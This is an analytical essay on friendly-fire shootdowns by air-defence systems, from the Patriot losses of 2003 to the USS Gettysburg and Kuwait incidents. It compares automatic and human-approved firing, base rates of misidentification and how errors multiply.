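If so, the approval requirement worked as designed and the Tornado was still shot down. The crew had a minute to decide whether to fire, and the symbol, the silent transponder and their training all favoured firing.

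### The F-16

On March 24, during the invasion, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM, an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

Like the crew that had destroyed the Tornado a day earlier, the pilot mistakenly fired at something friendly that seemed to be a threat. He had some reason to worry, because Patriot radars had repeatedly locked onto allied aircraft. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an account by Lambeth of pilots who had to manoeuvre violently, drop chaff to confuse the radar, and call control aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock.

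It is unclear how close the battery came to firing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that it had locked on to prepare for a launch. StrategyPage (2003) claimed that the crew had left the radar and launcher on automatic when they took cover from Iraqi mortar fire, and that the software apparently recognised the F-16 from its IFF signal. If so, the automatic mode correctly held fire with nobody at the console.

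The story is unconfirmed. A defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) instead attributed the lack of casualties to the distance between the radar and the main battery. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who witnessed the strike, recalled that everyone around him thought they were under Iraqi mortar attack, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The mortar fire in StrategyPage's version could therefore have been the American missile.

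### The F/A-18

Before the invasion, Patriot crews were already seeing missiles that did not exist. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, describes his time in Kuwait with the battalion that later fired at the F/A-18. Its radars showed false missile tracks and sometimes labelled friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18.

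A Patriot battery in Jordan had already had trouble with false tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing* (Texas National Security Review), attributes these "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft. Their pulses could produce the trajectory of a ballistic missile that wasn't there.

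After the Tornado shoot-down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. But a commander preparing for a possible attack would naturally order the launchers ready, and that order also allowed the system to fire automatically.

Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was returning from a bombing mission to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. What followed can be pieced together from Hawley and from two news reports on Central Command's summary of its investigation, The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*:

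1. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected what seemed to be the same missile and concluded that it was the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident.
3. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
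4. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired two interceptors.
5. White saw two flashes through his night-vision equipment and tried to evade. His father, who had spoken to Navy officials, said that the missiles destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds.

Hawley writes that the tactical director only wanted to get ready to engage. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, which is a case of mode confusion.

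The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make this a deliberate shot. In the passage NBC News quotes from Central Command's summary, however, the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and two missiles were then launched. That is compatible with Hawley's version. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but its summary gave no details.

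#### What the missiles were chasing

Accounts differ on whether the system misclassified White's jet or fired at a false track. Central Command concluded that the crews mistook the jet for a missile, and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, also described a misclassified aircraft. By 2017, Hawley was describing a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. On this account, the interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that finds its target with its own seeker as it gets close. It searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and hit White's jet because the jet happened to be there.

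If the system had put the wrong label on White's own track, a successful IFF check might have exposed the mistake and saved him. But a false track has no transponder, so White's could have been working without making any difference. The dispute may never be settled because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

Riggs's sources also told him that the crew could have called up data showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors had launched before anyone could check. Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, had more time. White's wingman also began to appear on its display as an enemy missile. Officers there had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the wingman survived.

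The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its display. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs had left the battery before the shoot-down and relied on unnamed sources for these events. If those sources are right, Patriot operators overruled the system twice in two days, once because they had time to check and once because they had just watched it fail.

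### What the Defense Science Board found

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board studied how Patriot had performed. It considered the missile defence a substantial success because no Iraqi ballistic missile caused any damage or loss of life to coalition forces. It was much more critical of how Patriot dealt with friendly aircraft.

Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks nearly as well as people assumed. A battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own battalion.

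Its last criticism was of Patriot's design. The largely automatic protocol, and the training to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

The Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, connecting air-defence systems better, and giving operators more control over what Patriot did. The full report is classified, but Hawley reproduces some unclassified extracts. In these, the Board called for a "man-in-the-loop" approach instead of a fully automated one, and for training on confusing scenarios that included "unbriefed surprises".

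More operator control would have helped in the F/A-18 case, where an officer released a shot without meaning to. It would have helped less in the Tornado case, where the Patriot crew had probably chosen to fire. That crew needed better information and a reason to doubt the symbol on its screen.

### How many shots and how many hits

The published figures on Patriot's record in Iraq look inconsistent partly because they count different things:

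| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged, with eight successes and one probable success | Defense Science Board |
| 11 | Engagements by U.S. units: those nine and the two jets | Hawley |
| 12 | The same eleven and the F-16 incident | Ding |
| 22 | Interceptors fired | NBC News |

Hawley calculates that two of 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Ding counts three of 12, or 25%, but Patriot did not launch anything in his extra case, so 18% is the better figure for wrongful engagements. The 22 interceptors average two per engagement, the same number fired at White.

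The number of Iraqi missiles is harder to establish. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, gives Central Command's count of 15: nine destroyed and six that Patriot crews did not fire at because of where they were going to land. According to NBC News, Central Command officials told reporters that Patriots had downed at least ten of 17 missiles fired at Kuwait. The Defense Science Board's count of nine is more reliable because other sensors had observed enough of eight engagements for the board to call them successes.

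### Who was to blame

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director in the F/A-18 case receive a formal reprimand from a general officer. It decided there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias.

The timing supports Hawley. If White's father was right about the missiles' flight, the tactical director had less than ten seconds to realize that his order had fired them, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and order the abort. The violation of launch procedures is a better argument for holding somebody at the scene responsible, but outsiders cannot judge how serious it was without the details.

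The recommendation apparently led to nothing. When Central Command released its summary in December 2004, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want the soldiers punished either. He told Riggs he blamed the failure to warn Navy and Air Force pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

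The Army board's own findings support much of the case for the defence. Hawley quotes the board's criticism of the "fascination with and blind faith in technology" around Patriot, and its view that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board also criticised training that emphasised rote drills over high-level judgement. These findings are hard to reconcile with reprimanding an officer for failing to exercise that judgement in a few seconds.

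In Hawley's view, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and the causes of the shoot-downs went back years. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and operators' training and procedures did not include warnings about it. Designers had automated what they could and left crews to "take care of" the rest, without checking whether people could do that job. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

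Ding puts more of the responsibility on procurement. He objects that two established theories of military accidents focus on what happens after a weapon enters service, when many of the decisions that matter for safety have already been made. According to normal accidents theory, failures are inevitable in complex, fast-moving systems because the parts interact in ways nobody foresees. According to the theory of high-reliability organisations, experienced people in a good safety culture can prevent such failures.

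Raytheon won a contract to modernise Patriot's software in 1985 and developed it by the waterfall method, in which developers fix the requirements first, then design, build and test in sequence. Soldiers therefore try the system only when it is too late to change the basic design. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

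Ding also points to an earlier Patriot failure in 1991, when a timing error in the software left a battery unable to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

Ding's argument is strong for the Tornado, because testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. But several causes of that accident had little to do with procurement. The Mode 1 codes were missing, the communications equipment was in transit, and planners had routed aircraft without considering the batteries. Ding accepts that the F/A-18 case fits normal accidents theory better, since the ghost tracks were relatively unpredictable during development. Yet batteries in Jordan and Kuwait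 had been reporting false tracks since before the invasion, so the Army had time to warn people about them before April 2003.

Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because the crews had so little time and information. That is probably true of the crew that fired at White, but the battery that spared his wingman is a counterexample, if Riggs's sources are right. The British board's finding about the Tornado also suggests that a crew trained to look for false alarms could have made better use of the minute it had.

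### What the Army changed

The most direct change was Weapon Safe, a control that did the same job as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. Armed Forces Journal reported in 2011 that it requires the operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track. Had it been in use on April 2, 2003, the crew would still have had to approve the shot after making the launchers ready.

The Army also revised Patriot's chain of command to add oversight of firing decisions, and developed a software package, PDB-6, to address many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system was not always right. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry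 of Defence was carrying out these recommendations in 2004.

Hawley was much less satisfied with what happened to the crews. Weapon Safe increased the need for training because it changed how operators had to use the system. Armed Forces Journal reported that, after a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, found that Patriot's growing complexity required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

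In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened its training since the accidents and had mostly added material to old courses. It still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. The development process had not changed much either. He saw the same late testing, with little time or money left for redesign, in the programmes for Patriot's successors.

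## Other mistaken shots, with and without a human decision

If automatic mode itself makes supervised weapons dangerous, as people often claim, wrongful engagements should mostly occur when the machine controls firing, and rarely when a person has to approve the shot. The Patriot cases of 2003 are mixed, because a crew probably chose to fire at the Tornado, while an automatic mode fired at the F/A-18. Other accidents allow a broader but still rough test.

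Below, a shot counts as a human decision if somebody approved firing at the particular object the weapon shot at, even if a computer had mislabeled that object. Otherwise, it counts as a machine decision.

### Guns that chose the wrong target

On June 4, 1996, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a practice target during a naval exercise about 2,400 km west of Hawaii. The Japanese destroyer Yugiri was supposed to shoot at the target with its Phalanx gun, but the gun hit the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived.

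The Phalanx gun either locked onto the Intruder from the start or found the towed target first, then followed the cable up to the aircraft. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire too early, while the Intruder was still within range. The officer meant the gun to fire at the target, but his order let it fire at anything that met its criteria. An aircraft towing a target can easily meet the gun's limits on speed and direction.

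The missed check was simple. If the cable was 3 km long and the Intruder flew at 150 metres per second, the target would have reached any given point 20 seconds after the aircraft. In an exercise, waiting that long would have done no harm.

Phalanx guns on American ships had already hit other American ships in similar mistakes. In October 1989, the gun on USS El Paso destroyed a practice drone, then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some of the rounds hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released radar-confusing chaff against an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody. In both cases, the gun correctly detected something in the air but could not take account of the ship behind it.

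#### Lohatla

On October 12, 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, an Oerlikon GDF-005, a computerised anti-aircraft gun with two 35 mm barrels, swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. The accident is often cited, on weak evidence, as a case of a robot gun killing its own side.

An army spokesman said at first that the gun appeared to have jammed and then opened fire uncontrollably. Press reports suggested a possible software fault. The official inquiry reportedly blamed a broken pin in the mechanism that turns the gun, and according to later accounts the crew was using the gun manually against a ground target. If those accounts are right, the computer had not selected anyone as a target, and the accident was more like a vehicle's steering failing than a mistaken engagement.

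Accounts also differ on how long the gun fired. The two barrels together fire about 1,100 rounds a minute, or 18 a second. According to one early report, the gun emptied two 250-round magazines, which would take about 27 seconds. Later accounts put the burst at 15 to 20 rounds, or about one second. Only the longer burst might have left someone time to intervene, for example by cutting the power.

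#### Iron Dome and the machine-gun fire

On March 25, 2018, Iron Dome launched about 20 interceptors at heavy machine gun bullets that it had classified as rockets from Gaza. The Israeli military blamed the mistake, which killed no one, on the system being set too sensitively.

It is unclear whether a soldier approved any of these launches. If one did, the approval was a weak check on the machine's identification, because the operator would have been looking at the same false tracks. A rocket from Gaza can land within seconds, so there was also hardly any time to question them.

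A sensitive setting is easier to justify for Iron Dome than it would be for Patriot, because an interceptor fired at bullets mostly wastes money. At the commonly quoted price of about $50,000 each, 20 interceptors cost about $1 million. One launcher holds 20, so an enemy who learned to trigger the system with gunfire could also empty launchers before sending real rockets.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

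The deadliest mistaken firing by an Aegis ship resulted from a human decision. On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the cruiser's crew fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board, including 66 children.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the ship's Aegis computer system had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. The crew nevertheless believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending to attack them. Crew members reported that the aircraft was coming down, and one reported a military code associated with F-14s. That code had probably come from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his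 IFF equipment trained on the airport while the airliner flew away from it. Another sailor looked in an airline timetable but failed to match the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

The captain had a little under four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, which is a long time in air defence. He had warnings broadcast during that time, several of them on a military frequency the airliner could not receive. Then he turned the key that allowed the missiles to launch.

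Nobody used those minutes to compare two altitude readings taken a few seconds apart, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The large screens made this harder because they did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so somebody had to compare successive altitudes on a small one. Researchers who later reconstructed the event found another possible source of the error. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anybody who asked about the old number would have been given the American aircraft's altitude.

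The frigate USS Sides was nearby and tracking the same airliner, and its captain judged that the plane was no threat. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gun battle. Fogarty's team thought the Vincennes's crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit their expectation of an attack.

Fogarty also concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. *Machine Failing* argues that this standard is too narrow, because software can meet its written requirements even if its display hides the most important fact about an aircraft. Ding blames the early stages of procurement, as he does for Patriot, and cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90% of the decisions that matter for safety are made in those stages.

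### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then waited for the Americans to strike back but did not close its airspace. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards crew operating a Russian-made Tor short-range air-defence missile system shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

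Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had about ten seconds to decide. The operator was supposed to get permission before firing, but Hajizadeh said the operator's communications failed and he fired without it.

Iran's civil aviation authority later reported another error. The crew had moved the launcher and not realigned it properly, so its north reference was off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner flying away from Tehran's main airport therefore seemed to be approaching the city from the south-west. The authority concluded that the crew would not have fired if any one of several failures had not occurred.

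Most of this comes from the Iranian state, which for three days had denied shooting down the aircraft. A Canadian government team that examined the evidence in 2021 found no sign that anyone had planned the attack, but it criticised Iran for not supporting much of its explanation with evidence. Hajizadeh's ten seconds also cannot account for the second missile, which the operator fired about half a minute after the first. By then he'd had several times as long to look at an aircraft that was climbing like any other departing airliner.

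This case counts against the view that requiring human approval is enough. An Iranian rule required the operator to have an order from his superiors before firing, and he was not supposed to fire if he got no reply. But the rule was only an instruction to him, and the weapon would still launch if he fired without permission.

### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

In the early hours of December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two U.S. Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its crew of two ejected, and the other missed. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) confirms that nobody died or suffered a major injury.

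Gettysburg is an Aegis ship, but nothing the Navy has released suggests an automatic mode fired the missiles. The investigators blamed a decision by the commanding officer and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Press accounts of the investigation don't give the firing mode or how long he had to decide.

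He and his team thought they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area. The fullest accounts of how they came to think so are in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and in Air Force Times:

1. At about 5 p.m. the carrier launched strikes on Yemen, which Gettysburg had not helped to plan. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.
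2. Commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The cruiser's captain was surprised by this and called his superiors to object.
3. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the cruiser lost Link 16, the data network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions.
4. The jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard Gettysburg concluded that every friendly aircraft had already landed.
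5. The cruiser reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.
6. The two Super Hornets appeared on the cruiser's displays as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

A new watch was also taking over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025). The people on duty when the captain fired did not know the ship's IFF was faulty.

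#### Why it mattered that nobody knew

A missing IFF reply is much stronger evidence of a missile when the equipment works than when it is faulty. Suppose one in ten unknown tracks near the carrier is a missile and the rest are friendly jets. If working IFF shows a reply from 98% of friendly jets and from no missiles, a track with no reply has about an 85% chance of being a missile. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, the chance falls to about 18%.

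| | Missiles with no reply | Friendly jets with no reply | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF works (98% of replies shown) | 100 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 85% |
| IFF is faulty (50% shown) | 100 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 18% |

The display looks the same in both rows, so a captain who mistakes the situation in the second row for the one in the first will be confident for what would normally be a good reason. Several sailors had noticed the faults during the cruise, but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

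According to The Washington Times (2025), the report mentioned other evidence, "multiple data points" from which the crew should have known the aircraft were friendly. The crew could have checked by asking the carrier whether all of its jets had landed.

#### Calls to stop

Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. Around the time of the first shot, someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on a track that others had called a missile. The battle watch captain could have ordered the ship to break off or hold fire but did not do so for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

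An order after five minutes was too late to prevent the second shot. Somebody would have had to understand the radio call, work out which ship was firing and contact it in less than a minute. A supervisor faces the same problem in automatic mode, although here the battle watch captain was trying to overrule a person rather than a machine.

The second Super Hornet may have survived by luck. Its pilot used his afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out, and felt the jet shake as the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The Washington Times writes that the missile "deactivated" before impact, which could mean somebody aborted it, but nothing else in the public accounts supports that. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

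#### A trained crew with faulty equipment

Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. The Navy had planned a ten-day joint exercise before the deployment but cut it to two days because of a shortage of refuelling ships. An official told investigators that when the crews found something that did not work, they had to move on to the next item on the list.

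The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the accident, but it also lists a malfunctioning IFF system among the things that went wrong. The statement may refer only to the missiles or the aircraft. It fits poorly with what Navy officials told reporters: that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The investigators still held the captain responsible because he could have known about the faults and allowed for them. They also found that his team had been unable to help him regain an understanding of the situation. The admiral who signed off on the investigation wrote that he himself had failed to assess the growing risk in the group.

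### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of March 2, 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. In the first official account, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", and many readers thought of missile batteries on the ground.

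Within a day or so, new reports cast doubt on that explanation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the episode who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. The Wall Street Journal then reported, from three unnamed sources, that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) could not confirm this but found it plausible, because one of the jets had lost its tail fins and everyone had survived. Both facts suggest a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind, since a large missile fired from the ground would usually do more damage.

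The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before and more drones were coming in. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a source's account that Kuwaiti forces saw the jets approaching on radar and fired. In June, Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level raid on an American base had caused the confusion, but they had an obvious interest in taking the credit. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) describes the story of the single Kuwaiti fighter as uncorroborated too.

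If a fighter pilot fired on the F-15Es, he skipped or misread checks that he had time for. A former U.S. Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the first step is to challenge the other aircraft's transponder, and that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should then go and look. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on, but he said that even if they were off, that would be no reason to shoot at aircraft that showed no hostile intent.

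New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asked whether a crew, its software or both had failed to recognise the jets' IFF signals, which is a fair question about any such loss. But the case is poor evidence about AI or automatic fire, because on the leading account a pilot chose to fire three times. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, still lists three jets lost to friendly fire without identifying a shooter or cause.

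The cause is even less clear for an American F-16 that crashed near the coast of Oman on December 4, 2026. Its pilot survived. Reuters reported in the Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter jet* that investigators were considering friendly fire. Iran's armed forces said another American F-16 had shot it down, while an Iranian news agency credited the Iranian army.

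### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who decided, and mode | Time available | Wrong belief | Missed check | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugiri, 1996 | Gun, after an early order to fire | Seconds, but no hurry | The aircraft was out of reach | Waiting until it had passed | 0 |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Disputed; reportedly manual, with a mechanical fault | 1 to 27 s | Perhaps none | Finding the fault beforehand | 9 |
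| Iron Dome, 2018 | Machine classified; human approval unclear | Seconds | Bullets were rockets | Less sensitive settings | 0 |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain approved | Under 4 min | A fighter was diving to attack | Comparing two altitudes | 290 |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Operator fired without permission | About 10 s, by Iran's account | An airliner was a cruise missile | Getting permission; realigning the launcher | 176 |
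| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain approved; mode not public | Not public | Jets were cruise missiles | Asking whether all jets had landed | 0 |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Probably a fighter pilot | Not public | Jets were probably Iranian | Transponder, then a visual check | 0 |

Disasters can happen without automatic mode. People decided to fire in the two worst cases, which killed 466 in total. Of the cases in the table where no person decided to fire, the deadliest killed nine, and a broken pin may have caused those deaths.

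However, the death tolls are weak evidence of which mode is safer, because they depend mostly on what was in the line of fire. A Phalanx has a range of only a couple of kilometres and rarely has an airliner within reach, while the missiles on the Vincennes could hit a passenger jet at cruising height. If Jarrett's rounds had struck a crowded compartment on the Missouri, the death toll from automatic fire would be much higher.

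Automatic firing would not have had the same effect in each of these cases. An automatic Aegis might well have spared Iran Air 655. The crew's errors were in what they told one another, while the computer showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Aegis's full automatic mode is also meant for anti-ship cruise missiles, which an airliner at 12,000 feet does not resemble. Automatic firing might have made the Gettysburg case worse. The ship's computer had lost track of which aircraft were friendly, and a system set to fire at unknown objects approaching the carrier might have shot at all three jets, including the one that the crew targeted and let go. In Tehran, the result would probably have been the same with an automatic Tor, because the launcher's north alignment was wrong.

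So a human decision protects people when the person has information that the machine lacks and uses it. In most of these cases, that information was readily available. The captain of the Sides had it, and so did the lawyer who saw the friendly markings. Extra time did not guarantee that anybody would look for it, as the four minutes on the Vincennes show, but it's hard to see how anyone at Lohatla could have looked in the one second they may have had.

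### Why there is no accident rate

Accident counts cannot show whether automatic mode is more dangerous than semi-automatic mode, because there is no public count of the hours that supervised weapons spend in each mode or the shots they fire in it.

Suppose that, over some period, automatic mode caused two wrongful engagements and human approval caused four. If crews used automatic mode for 1% of the hours, it was about 50 times as dangerous per hour as human approval. If they used it for 90%, the same counts would make human approval 18 times as dangerous per hour. Both extremes are realistic for some weapon, since close-in guns may well run in automatic mode for most of the time their ships are at sea, while Aegis crews rarely select full automatic.

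Even a complete record would leave a choice about what to divide by. Take two invented weapons:

| | Automatic gun | Semi-automatic missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in use | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Shots | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong shots | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong shots per 1,000 hours | 0.1 | 2 |
| Wrong shots per 100 shots | 5 | 2 |

The gun is 20 times safer per hour but two and a half times more dangerous per shot. The hourly figure is the relevant one for a sailor deciding whether to leave the gun on overnight, but the per-shot figure should matter more to a pilot the gun has just started tracking.

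Crews also choose automatic mode when the sky is most crowded, so a higher rate of mistakes in that mode might be caused by the raid rather than the machine. A fair comparison would need crews to use different modes in similar attacks, which no navy is going to arrange.

Publicity also distorts the list of known cases. Nobody can hide the loss of an airliner, but an interceptor that misses or a gun that fires into empty water may never make the news. The list also leaves out wrong shots that people prevented. The third Super Hornet is on record only because the other two led to an investigation. When a crew rejects a bad track and nothing else goes wrong, nobody investigates.

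The closest thing to a public rate of mistaken shots is the 18% of American Patriot engagements in Iraq in 2003 that were against friendly aircraft. Calculating a separate rate for each firing mode would require knowing how each of the other nine engagements came about. The Army itself may not have a complete record, because one battalion's data recorders were reportedly not working.

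## How one error becomes many

Automatic fire can multiply a mistake in four ways. The system may screen so many friendly aircraft that even a tiny error rate produces several wrong shots. It may fire again before anyone can stop it. Every battery may have the same fault. An enemy's automatic weapons may also fire back. The 2003 war in Iraq provides evidence for the effects of screening many aircraft and of shared faults. There is less evidence of automatic weapons repeating a wrong shot, and no public record of opposing automatic weapons escalating a battle by themselves.

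### Rare errors among many friendly aircraft

Suppose a system labels 0.1% of friendly aircraft as missiles, recognises 95% of real missiles, and fires automatically at everything it labels a missile. If ten missiles arrive while it is tracking 1,000 friendly aircraft, it fires on average at 9.5 missiles and one friendly aircraft. With 10,000 friendly aircraft, the same software fires at ten of them on average, so about half of its targets are friendly.

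| Friendly tracks | Missiles | Wrongful engagements | Correct engagements | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 95 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 51% |
| 41,000 | 9 | 41 | 8.6 | 83% |

The share of wrong shots depends on the base rate, the proportion of real missiles among everything the radar detects. The last row uses the ratio from Iraq in 2003, about 4,600 coalition sorties for each ballistic missile engaged. The Defense Science Board rounded this to "4,000-to-1".

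Patriot shot down two friendly jets, or one for every 20,500 sorties, an error rate about 20 times lower than the 0.1% of the invented system in the table. Those two jets still made up 18% of the engagements by American Patriot units. Because there were only nine missiles to shoot at, shooting down even one friendly jet would have made 10% of the engagements wrong.

Counting sorties understates how many chances Patriot had to make a mistake, because several batteries could track the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the number of batteries at about 60 and the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". The U.S. Army counted 54 batteries in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. If every battery had seen every sortie, which is impossible, there would have been between 2.2 and 2.5 million observations, and fewer than one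 in a million would have led to a wrong shot. A test with 10,000 friendly aircraft would have had less than a 1% chance of revealing an error that rare.

Wrong labels were much more common than wrong shots, though. One battery reportedly saw 15 false missiles on its display in a single day and held fire. The two losses were the cases in which a bad label got past every other check. Testers found the problem before the war, and looking for bad labels gave them a better chance of doing so than looking for wrong shots would have.

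Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how American forces expected heavy missile attacks during the invasion but quickly gained control of the air, and the sky filled with their own aircraft. Even if a crew changed no settings, its share of wrong shots could have risen from roughly the figure in the table's first row towards the figure in its last.

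The Army has since restricted Patriot's automatic mode. According to Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. A limit based on target type would not by itself have protected the two jets in 2003, because the system showed them as missiles.

### Shots before a halt

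A wrong shot is worse if the weapon fires several more before anyone can stop it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on its power, rate of fire, range and ammunition supply, and on how long the crew takes to step in.

Suppose a system in automatic mode fires every five seconds at a group of friendly aircraft. The crew needs 20 seconds to notice the mistake, agree that it is one and stop the system. By then the system has launched four times, at 0, 5, 10 and 15 seconds. If it fired every second, it would launch 20 times. In semi-automatic mode, a crew that approved the first shot by mistake would still have to approve each later shot before the system could fire it.

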